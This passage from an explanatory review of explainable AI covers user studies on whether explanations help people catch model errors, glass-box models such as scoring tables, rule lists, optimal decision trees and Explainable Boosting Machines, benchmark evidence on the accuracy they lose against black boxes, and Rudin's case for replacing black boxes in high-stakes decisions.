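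Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them with altered cases. This is a problem for methods validated only with satisfaction surveys. It also complicates the earlier finding that automatic metrics correlate weakly with people's ratings, because even a metric that matched the ratings perfectly could be a poor measure of usefulness.

Fidelity metrics have done no better so far. Colin and colleagues report that none of the ones they tested predicted when a heatmap would help people. In the fraud and credit study, using zero as the baseline produced the best deletion scores, but reviewers found those explanations the most confusing. Another version scored best on insertion and sparsity (how far an explanation concentrates on a few features), but reviewers also found it confusing. Sparser explanations went with lower confidence, although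 many researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

Fidelity still matters. An explanation that misdescribes the model can help people only by luck, and large errors did harm in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. But once a method is reasonably faithful, other things seem to matter more, such as whether the person can recognise what the explanation points to. Fidelity metrics are much more useful for rejecting bad explanations than for choosing among the rest.

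### Where explanations help

Explanations help most clearly when the user already suspects a particular fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests this with models deliberately trained to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the correct label in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. In their user study, the researchers told only one of two groups of practitioners about possible cues. They conclude that explanations can reveal that a model relies on a visible cue if the user knows about the cue in advance. When users did not know what to look for, the methods tested could not reliably detect the problem.

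This matches the result for huskies and wolves, where the cue was visible and easy to name. It also limits the use of explanations for auditing. A hospital that suspects its X-ray model of relying on the ward's label in the image can check a heatmap for it, but heatmaps that show nothing suspicious are weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on other spurious cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic account and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect cues that nobody has identified beforehand.

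Explanations can also help when the AI is much better than the person. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that, in one of them, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's ability to detect deceptive text. If the AI is far more accurate than people, as it was with the hotel reviews, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy. This is useful if the law or company policy requires a person to decide, but it is a weak reason to provide explanations when the person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

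The same paper estimates that participants could do better than with the AI's prediction alone, by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other, if explanations helped them make full use of the information in each case. So there was still room for explanations to help, despite the disappointing results.

Explanations may fail to help because people don't know what to do with them. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary decisions, such as choosing a drug dose with an AI's help. The participants named 60 actions they would take, including calling a pharmacist or talking to a student's parents, and 12 kinds of information they would need. The interviews show what people would want from an explanation, but not whether providing it would improve their decisions. One doctor, asked how knowing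 the model's variables would affect their actions, struggled to think of any effect and said they would trust the system more, but trust alone can't help a doctor notice a wrong dose.

### Why people over-rely

Buçinca and colleagues attribute over-reliance on AI partly to the effort of checking its explanations. To benefit from an explanation, a person has to understand it, compare it with the case and decide whether the recommendation follows. People often use mental shortcuts instead, even in medical diagnosis. They may then take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without examining the content.

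Another reason is that explanations are persuasive. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's explanations made listeners more likely to agree, even when the explanations were wrong. Highlighting only the words that support the AI's answer is in effect an argument for that answer. The researchers therefore also highlighted the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People became less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI's recommendation still has to find the right answer.

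Persuasive explanations are most dangerous when they are false. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times more likely to trust a biased model when its explanations were misleading than when the explanations revealed the bias.

The apartment experiments point to a third cause, too much information. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw the model's weights focused on them so much that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, which essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. This is good evidence for their theory, although a lender could use the same remedy only if its software could recognise unusual applicants.

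Making people decide before they see the AI's answer may also help. In the third apartment experiment, participants first estimated every price on their own, and those who saw the weights were then better at correcting the model's mistakes than similar participants in the first two experiments. This compares separate experiments, so it is only suggestive. But Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people also did best when they had to make a preliminary decision. Deciding first takes longer, though, and a busy loan officer might start entering careless guesses.

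People might also learn when to distrust an AI if they found out how its recommendations had turned out, but most of these experiments gave them little time to learn. Colin and colleagues' participants spent five to eight minutes on the task, while a fraud analyst may use the same system for years. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) includes ten studies that gave participants feedback on how well they were doing during the main task. Those studies supplied 98 measurements of performance, but 36 came from the beer, book and admission-test tasks, which took about a quarter of an hour.

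## How do glass-box models work?

A glass-box model is its own explanation, so the developer has to find one that predicts well and has a form people can follow. This is often harder than training a black box.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few yes-or-no features and adds them up. The CHADS₂ score for stroke risk, for example, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. Experts used to choose such points by judgement or by rounding the weights of a statistical model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, calculate them from data. One of their tables estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant in patients having a biopsy:

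| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Clearly outlined margin | −5 |
| Spiky margin | 2 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 |

A second table converts the total into a risk, such as 64.8% for 4 points. A 65-year-old patient with an oval, clearly outlined lesion has −4 points and a risk of 13.8%. Without the clear outline, she would have 1 point and a risk of 42.4%.

Simply rounding a model's weights to whole numbers makes a poor scoring table. Weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which drops half the features and makes the first no more important than the next two. Doubling the weights before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which keeps the fourth feature and the first feature's larger weight. FasterRisk searches for a model with few features and fractional weights, then collects others with different features that fit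 nearly as well. It tries many multipliers on each model before rounding the weights one at a time.

It therefore returns a collection of tables. A second table for the same patients drops the oval shape, adds a point for being 45 or over, and predicts about equally well. Researchers call all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. A doctor can pick the table that best fits medical knowledge, but neither is the only possible account of the data.

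A lender could replace the loan model with a table that gives applicants 2 points for steady income, 3 for low debt and 2 for no missed payments, and lend to those who score 7. All eight decisions would be correct.

### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies settles the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a list that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, based on records that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to examine COMPAS:

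1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Anyone can find something to object to here. For example, a 19-year-old man with no record gets a yes, while a 19-year-old woman with no record gets a no.

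The CORELS algorithm builds rule lists one rule at a time, using a method called branch and bound. For each unfinished list, it calculates a limit on how good any completed version could be. If that limit is no better than the best list so far, it discards the unfinished list and every list that starts with it. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is provably optimal for the training data and the candidate rules. With hundreds of rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually finds the optimal list within seconds and proves it optimal in about ten minutes.

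Decision trees allow a similar search. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) looks for the tree d that minimises

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λH(d)

where ℓ is the share of training cases the tree gets wrong, H is its number of endings, called leaves, and λ is the price of a leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

Suppose the lender's records contain all eight kinds of applicant in equal numbers. A tree that refuses everyone has one leaf and gets one case in eight wrong, so R is 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135. The tree with all three questions has four leaves and no errors, so R is 0.04. But no single question reduces the errors, because most applicants on both sides of it should still be refused. An algorithm that adds a question only if it immediately reduces errors would never add the first one.

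Most traditional decision-tree algorithms are greedy, meaning that at each step they pick the question that best separates the cases, without looking ahead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares two trees for Monk 2, a classic test dataset. The greedy algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves, while the optimal tree for the chosen balance of accuracy and size has 9.

The optimal tree came from GOSDT, which Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. GOSDT also uses bounds. In the loan example, once it has found the tree that scores 0.04, it can skip every tree with five or more leaves, because their leaves alone would add at least 0.05 to the score. It also detects when different questions lead to the same group of cases, and solves that group only once.

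The number of possible trees still grows exponentially with depth. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found that greedy choices harm performance most near the top of the tree, so their algorithm searches thoroughly there and chooses greedily further down. It is over 100 times faster than the best exact methods, with a negligible loss in performance.

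Even an optimal tree can be too large to read. Babbar and colleagues cite user research showing that people find trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. The developer controls the tree's size through λ, the penalty on leaves, and a low penalty may produce a tree too large to understand. Keeping models small also takes more computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares 16 glass-box methods, reports that those designed to find sparse structures take significantly longer to train.

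### Additive models and the Explainable Boosting Machine

A tree has to cut age or income into ranges. A generalized additive model instead draws a curve for each feature and adds up the heights:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve, and g puts the expected output on a scale where the terms can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds.

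The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a modern generalized additive model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it is trained. EBM goes through the features one at a time, using each feature alone to fit a very small tree to the remaining errors. After many rounds, each feature's trees add up to a curve, and EBM averages these curves across models trained on different samples of the data.

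In the loan example, training starts from the average score of 35. Applicants with a steady income (A) average 45 and the others 25, so the first tree for A predicts +10 or −10. If the algorithm adds only a tenth of each tree, A's curve moves to ±1, then the curve for low debt (B) to ±1.5 and the curve for no missed payments (C) to ±1. The next round moves them another 0.9, 1.35 and 0.9 away from zero, and they eventually settle at ±10, ±15 and ±10. Steady income is then worth 20 points, low debt 30 and no missed payments 20. These are the same weights as in the earlier LIME surrogate, and every predicted score is again wrong by 10 points.

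The solution is to add terms for pairs. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fit the single curves first, then rank every pair of features by how well it accounts for the remaining errors, and keep the best few. In the loan model, low debt makes no difference to the remaining errors, which depend only on A and C:

| | Missed a payment | No missed payments |
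|---|---|---|
| No steady income | +10 | −10 |
| Steady income | −10 | +10 |

Adding this table makes all eight scores exact, while a table for either of the other pairs would not correct any. The removal values and the Shapley values gave A and C separate numbers, so neither showed that the two features add points only when both are present. The table shows an interaction, but the reader has to add it to the curves for A and C to see their combined effect. The total is 30 when both are present and −10 in the other three cases, a difference of 40 points.

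### The asthma term

The best-known argument for such models comes from the pneumonia case in the first section, which began with a large research project in the mid-1990s. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but another system, which learned readable rules, revealed the link between asthma and a *lower* risk of death.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary published by the science association AAAS, the researchers asked the doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care. The records therefore showed these patients' risk with intensive care, but the hospital needed to know their risk without it.

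The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected that pattern, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but had no way to tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received extra care, the networks might have rated them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression, a weighted sum, because they could change the weight for asthma directly.

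Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. The model has 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features, and asthma again lowers the predicted risk. A doctor who sees this can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the model's predictions.

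The curves also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed protective, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because the records contained no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal reading as 0.

This kind of inspection becomes difficult as models grow. For a second model, which predicts whether patients will soon return to hospital, Caruana and colleagues could show only the top 6 of 4,456 terms for each of three patients. Each term's contribution is exact, but a dangerous term could easily go unnoticed among thousands.

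Editing a model also requires judgement. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for redrawing the curves and used it with a physician on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. The tool showed that this second change lowered accuracy by only 0.0004 and mostly affected women, who live longer.

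Seven data scientists then tried the tool on a loan model that rated people with almost no debt as less likely to repay. Five thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five flattened the curve anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. One participant worried that people could add any relationship they liked to a model. An edited model is as readable as before, but its curves no longer come only from the data, so an auditor needs a record of the changes.

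### When features are correlated

A curve describes its model exactly, but another model with different curves may predict equally well. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several causes. For example, a pair term can absorb the effects of single features. The loan model's formula, 10 + 30B + 40AC, has no separate term for steady income, while the additive version above has one worth 20 points, yet both give identical scores. Requiring every term to average zero settles which version to use, but does not help when features are correlated.

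Suppose again that the lender's records include a copy of B, the low-debt column. An EBM that fits a tree to B first in each round and adds a tenth of each tree would give B 15.8 points and the copy 14.2, so each column would look about half as important as low debt really is. Another algorithm might give them 30 and 0, or 50 and −20. All three models fit the records perfectly, but they would score a future applicant differently if the two columns differed.

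Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with artificial data in which three features directly affect the outcome. They replaced one of these features with another that largely determined its value. The average test error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs, yet the new model included an effect for a feature that had no direct effect on the outcome. They also tested a training penalty that discourages correlated curves. The curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in more complicated ways, so it remained hard to tell what each feature contributed. They suggest giving experts several good models to compare instead of one.

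Caruana and colleagues also warn against treating the curves as causal, because adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the curves of correlated features.

### Better ways to handle interactions

Pair terms improve accuracy but make the model harder to read, because a feature's effect is spread over its own curve and every table it appears in. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, which instead gives a feature several curves, each for a different situation. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and one for days off. Eight in the morning adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

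CALM first trains a black box and uses it to find where a feature's effect depends on other features. It then divides the cases into regions where the effect is more uniform and fits a curve to the data in each region. In the loan model, steady income could be worth 40 points for applicants with no missed payments and nothing for other applicants. Adding 10 points for everyone and 30 for low debt then gives the exact scores. The payment record needs no curve of its own, but changing it can still move the score of an applicant with steady income by 40 points. CALM's charts mark these hidden jumps with a dotted line.

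In one study, 25 people correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM's charts and 34% using a standard model's curve and pair tables. Everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may have affected the result.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual interaction terms but chooses them differently. It starts with TabPFN, a large neural network trained on artificial tables to make predictions for new ones. A post-hoc method then lists the groups of features that matter jointly for each case, and the most frequent groups become terms in an EBM. On 79 small datasets, the resulting models ranked higher on average than EBMs with pairs chosen in the standard way.

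Using a post-hoc explanation method to suggest which features an explainable boosting machine (EBM) should group together is fairly safe. If the method suggests a useless group, the EBM gains an unnecessary term, but people can still read exactly how it makes its predictions. The method can also suggest groups of three features, which are harder to display than pairs.

### Prototype networks

Additive models suit tabular data because each column usually means something to people. A single pixel doesn't, so glass-box models for images generally keep a neural network for the early stages and make only the final stages readable.

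ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), classifies a photograph by comparing it with pieces of training pictures, called prototypes. The network turns each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers, measures its distance d from each prototype's list, and calculates

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a patch at a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The model keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up the scores with a weight for each class. A reader might learn that a bird was assigned to a species because its head resembled one training picture and its wing another.

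The final sum is easy to follow, but the distance comes from an ordinary neural network. The network may compute a large distance between two patches that look alike to a person, or a small distance between two that look different. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that artefacts of JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photograph files, could mislead ProtoPNet's matching. A prototype also doesn't show *why* two patches match. *This Looks Like That, Because...* (2020), by Meike Nauta and colleagues, therefore adds information on whether the network responded to properties such as colour, shape or texture.

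### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people have named, and then predicts the outcome from those properties alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues applied the idea to knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs and a final grade for the severity of arthritis. One way to train such a model is to minimise

loss = error on the outcome + λ × error on the concepts

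which requires the correct concept labels for the training pictures.

The advantage is that an expert can correct a concept. Suppose the lender's network reads scanned bank statements, predicts A, B and C, and enters them in the loan formula. For an applicant with a steady income and low debt, it wrongly predicts a missed payment. A loan officer who notices the error can change C from 0 to 1, which raises the score from 40 to 80.

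But the concepts may carry information that isn't part of their labels, a problem called leakage. Suppose the lender labels only A and B, and the network outputs probabilities. It could learn to output 0.99 for steady income when the applicant has missed no payments and 0.91 when they have missed one. Both numbers look like a confident yes, but the second stage can use the difference to recover C. The officer would see only two concepts, although the model used three. If the officer corrected the steady-income value to exactly 1, this would also change what the second stage inferred about missed payments.

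Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would close this channel, but the model could then no longer tell applicants who should score 80 from those who should score 40. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in real models and report that natural remedies don't fully prevent it. Margeloiu and colleagues used post-hoc methods in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) to examine where the concept predictions came from, and found that the predictions did not correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures.

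### Testing a glass-box model

Fidelity tests on the readable part of these models would find nothing wrong, because that part works exactly as it appears to, so developers need other tests. They can look for leakage by trying to predict unlabelled properties, such as missed payments, from the concept values. They can also retrain a model on different samples to see which parts change. The CALM researchers did this with five overlapping samples of each of their 24 datasets. For 77% of the features, all five models agreed on whether the feature needed more than one curve, and for 71%, they agreed on every feature used to divide the cases. Someone who read only one of the models couldn't tell which parts would change with a different sample.

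Developers should also test whether people can use what they read in a model, since participants in the apartment-price experiments often missed an obvious mistake by the model even when they could see its weights. Some faults, like the asthma term, are easy to read, but explaining them takes knowledge from outside the data.

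## Does a glass-box model cost accuracy?

On tabular data, such as a lender's records, the most thoroughly tested glass-box model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), usually predicts worse than the best black boxes, but often by very little, and on some datasets it predicts better. Developers often justify a black box by its accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a common belief that complex models always predict better than readable ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate glass box a false dichotomy, but neither position is quite right for tabular data.

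### Why there might be a cost

Glass-box models are restricted to keep them readable. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) usually combines features only in pairs, whereas LightGBM, a popular black box, adds up hundreds or thousands of decision trees that can each combine many features. If the outcome depends on combinations of more than two features, the EBM will miss some of them.

But a flexible model can also fit chance patterns in the training data that won't recur, so restricting the model may improve its predictions when training cases are few. And if the true relationship is as simple as the loan formula, a readable model need not lose any accuracy. *General Pitfalls* cites a finding by Hand, by then more than 15 years old, that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

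*Interpretable Machine Learning* also objects to how researchers measure the loss of accuracy. Most benchmarks use fixed datasets, but developers can clean their data after seeing what a model has learned. The pneumonia model's heart-rate curve showed that staff had entered normal readings as 0. Correcting such errors might make a readable model more accurate than a benchmark predicts, though the benchmarks below can't show how often this happens.

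### Evidence against a strict trade-off

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs to tune the models, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for tabular data. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the EBM and an additive neural network called IGANN best combined accuracy and readability among the newer additive models.

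A strict trade-off would mean that accuracy always falls as readability rises. A few readable models that match black boxes in accuracy are enough to disprove this, but readable models could still be less accurate on average.

"Commonly used" models can also include glass boxes. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by much the same team, compared five additive models with six others. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists linear or logistic regression and a decision tree among the six, both of which can be glass boxes.

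Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better on the most frequently reported measures. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases or more features, but their advantage narrowed over time. Additive models remained competitive, particularly on small datasets.

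The review covers far more applications than any single experiment, but the quality of the comparisons varies. Many papers didn't fully describe their data or the size of their networks. If a paper tried several versions of a model, Doohan and colleagues used the best result, which favours whichever model that paper's researchers put more effort into. Most of the networks were basic, so the review provides little evidence about boosted trees like LightGBM or the newest neural networks for tabular data.

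### What a 240-point gap means

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that glass-box models are less accurate. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. They then tested 16 models on these datasets, each with its default settings and up to 200 random combinations of other settings. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings for their model.

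The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points by having a lower error than another model on the same dataset, and gains more for beating a highly rated one. If one model's rating is D points above another's, its expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, or a 91% win rate. LightGBM was rated 1532 and the EBM 1292 when each used its best settings and a weighted average of several versions of the model (an ensemble). The gap of 240 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−240/400)) = 0.80, so LightGBM should win about four comparisons in five. Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap, since the margins of error were less than 30 points for each model.

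Elo ignores the size of each win. A model that is better by a hair on every dataset gets the same rating as one that is far better on every dataset. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report how far the best method's error is below each model's:

improvability = (model's error − best error) / model's error × 100%

Averaged over the 51 datasets, this was 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. If both averages applied to a single dataset, the EBM's error would be (1 − 0.083) / (1 − 0.144) = 1.07 times LightGBM's, or about 7% higher. Suppose a lender tests LightGBM on pairs of past borrowers, one who repaid and one who didn't, and LightGBM rates the one who repaid as safer in 80% of pairs. Its error is 20%, so the EBM's would be about 21.4%, and the EBM would rate about 78.6% of pairs correctly.

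By the same calculation, the linear models in the test had an error about 23% higher than the EBM's. A developer who compares a black box only with a linear model may therefore attribute to readability a loss of accuracy that a better glass-box model would mostly avoid.

The average conceals large differences between datasets. These are some of the results for tuned ensembles:

| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM |
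|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit, 150,000 cases | Pairs ranked correctly | 84.1% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| Customers leaving a company | Pairs ranked correctly | 81.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Blood donation, 748 cases | Pairs ranked correctly | 75.5% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Noise from an aerofoil | Typical error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 |
| Drug design, about 1,000 features | Typical error | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

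On the credit data, the EBM's disadvantage is no larger than the variation between repeated tests, so a lender with similar data would lose almost no accuracy by using it. The linear model's lead on the blood donation data means little because the results vary so much. On the aerofoil data, the EBM's error is a third higher than LightGBM's, and the best model's error is only 1.07, so an engineer would have good reason to reject the EBM there.

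### The ranking in late 2026

Since then, foundation models for tables, which are large pre-trained neural networks like TabPFN, have overtaken boosted trees. These models take the known cases of a new dataset as part of their input and need no further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own model, they are now the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks.

The full TabArena ranking appears in Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a report on another foundation model, dated 31 October. It has 99 entries, many of which are versions of the same model:

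| Model | Place | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1 | 1957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 25 | 1410 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned ensemble | 58 | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model, tuned ensemble | 94 | 988 | 33.8% |

The EBM's improvability figure rose because the best competitors improved, not because the EBM got worse. LightGBM now leads the EBM by 156 points, so it should win about 71% of their comparisons, and its average error is roughly 4% lower. Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM about 98% of the time. The EBM's error is about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's, and LightGBM's is about 15% higher. A developer who already accepts LightGBM's accuracy would therefore lose little more by switching to an EBM, but the loss of accuracy is much larger compared with the best model available.

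The loss of accuracy also seems larger for predicting numbers than for predicting labels. On the 13 datasets with a number to predict, LightGBM led the EBM by 365 rating points, which means an expected win rate of 89%. The EBM's rating is very uncertain here because the datasets are so few.

These rankings may not carry over to lending. TabArena includes only datasets that researchers can fairly split at random into training and test cases, whereas a lender uses past applicants to predict future ones. Prior Labs also tested its model on the BeyondArena benchmark, which includes splits by time and by group, such as testing on a hospital missing from the training data. Conventional neural networks, carefully tuned and combined, still led on those splits and on very large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, the foundation model matched the best conventional models on both the time and group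 splits.

### Why the studies differ

The choice of datasets explains part of the disagreement. TabArena excludes datasets with fewer than 500 training cases, where additive models might do relatively well. Results for a single application can also differ from the average in either direction. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), the EBM predicted the cost of claims significantly better than XGBoost, another widely used boosted-tree model.

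Tuning matters even more. The following TabArena ratings from 2025 show how the gap between the two models depends on it:

| | EBM | LightGBM | LightGBM's expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1202 | 1206 | 51% |
| Best settings | 1236 | 1450 | 77% |
| Ensemble of several settings | 1292 | 1532 | 80% |

With default settings, the EBM performs practically as well as LightGBM. Tuning and ensembling add 326 points to LightGBM's rating but only 90 to the EBM's. TabArena slightly favored the EBM, because its software failed to stop the EBM's training at the one-hour limit that applied to the other models.

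Ensembling also makes glass-box models harder to read. An average of several EBMs may contain many more pair tables than any one of them, and for yes-or-no outcomes, averaging the predicted probabilities no longer gives a simple sum of curves. The rating of 1292 is for such an ensemble. For a lender that wants one set of curves, the rating of 1236 is more relevant, although it also comes from averaging models trained on different parts of the data.

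A glass-box model can also score lower because of its settings. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) turned off the EBM's pair tables on 55 datasets to save computing time, and acknowledges that this may understate the EBM's accuracy. On the loan model, adding the right pair table raises the EBM's R² from 0.81 to 1. If a benchmark left that table out, the lower score could be mistaken for an effect of readability.

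The answer can also depend on how success is measured. Even without pair tables, the EBM makes all eight lending decisions correctly, so it loses no accuracy if the lender cares only about decisions. Leaving out the tables would matter if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates.

Some studies compare only glass boxes with each other. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested nine methods on 137 datasets with a number to predict and seven, some of them the same, on 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. For numbers, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were generally the most accurate. For yes-or-no outcomes, the order changed from dataset to dataset, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict which method would do best. *ParamBoost* (2026) found that the EBM, APLR and its own method consistently outperformed other additive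 models. Neither study can show how much accuracy a developer loses by avoiding black boxes, but both give reason to try several glass boxes before deciding that a readable model would be too inaccurate.

*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying an additive model and then more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. This is sensible advice for a lender, because the accuracy a glass-box model loses on the lender's own records matters more than the average loss across 51 datasets.

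### Images and text

The evidence from tables doesn't extend to photographs or text. An additive model with a curve for each pixel would predict badly, because the meaning of a pixel depends on the pixels around it. TabArena excluded image datasets that earlier researchers had converted into tables, including at least 16 of handwritten digits or letters, because specialised image models have made converting images into tables outdated.

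*Interpretable Machine Learning* maintains that readable models need not lose accuracy on images either, citing work such as prototype networks and concept bottleneck models. But these models still begin with an ordinary neural network. Their accuracy is evidence that developers can make the last stage readable without losing much accuracy, but it doesn't show that a model readable all the way from pixels to label would do as well. With text too, a model that adds up a weight for each word is easy to read but ignores word order, which large language models can use.

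## Should a black box be explained or replaced?

For high-stakes decisions based on tables of data, developers should try to replace a black box before trying to explain it, because a readable model often loses little accuracy and needs no second model to describe it. This part of Rudin's argument holds up well. Rudin's stronger claim, that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", is true of only some explanations. A readable model also does not automatically give rejected applicants what they need or what European law requires.

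### The argument for replacement

Rudin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. An explanation simpler than the black box is therefore wrong about some inputs.
3. In high-stakes decisions, people can't rely on an explanation that may be wrong about the case in front of them.
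4. Accurate models that people can read usually exist, so developers should use those.

A surrogate that agrees with a black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case in ten, and its reader can't tell which. Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly may rely on different features. Rudin makes this criticism of ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores used in US courts. The linear model gave weight to race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems not to be linear, so race could have received a weight even if COMPAS never used it. This criticism doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because a score that ignores race can still produce unfair results.

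COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of a model to replace. The three-rule list described earlier, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. With fewer entries, mistakes are also less likely. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 or more entries, would contain at least one, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

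Rudin argues that such scores are still used partly because companies profit from them. A company can charge for a secret score but not for three rules that anyone can copy, and it loses nothing if a typing error lengthens a prisoner's sentence.

The COMPAS example is less useful for judging post-hoc explanation, because COMPAS seems to be secret rather than complicated. Disclosing it would solve much of the problem. The comparison shows that courts can accept secrecy without gaining accuracy, but it doesn't show that explanations of complicated models fail.

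### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

The first two steps are sound for a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but many explanations cover much less. For example, "Without low debt, this applicant would have scored 50" is exactly true of the loan model but too incomplete to replace it.

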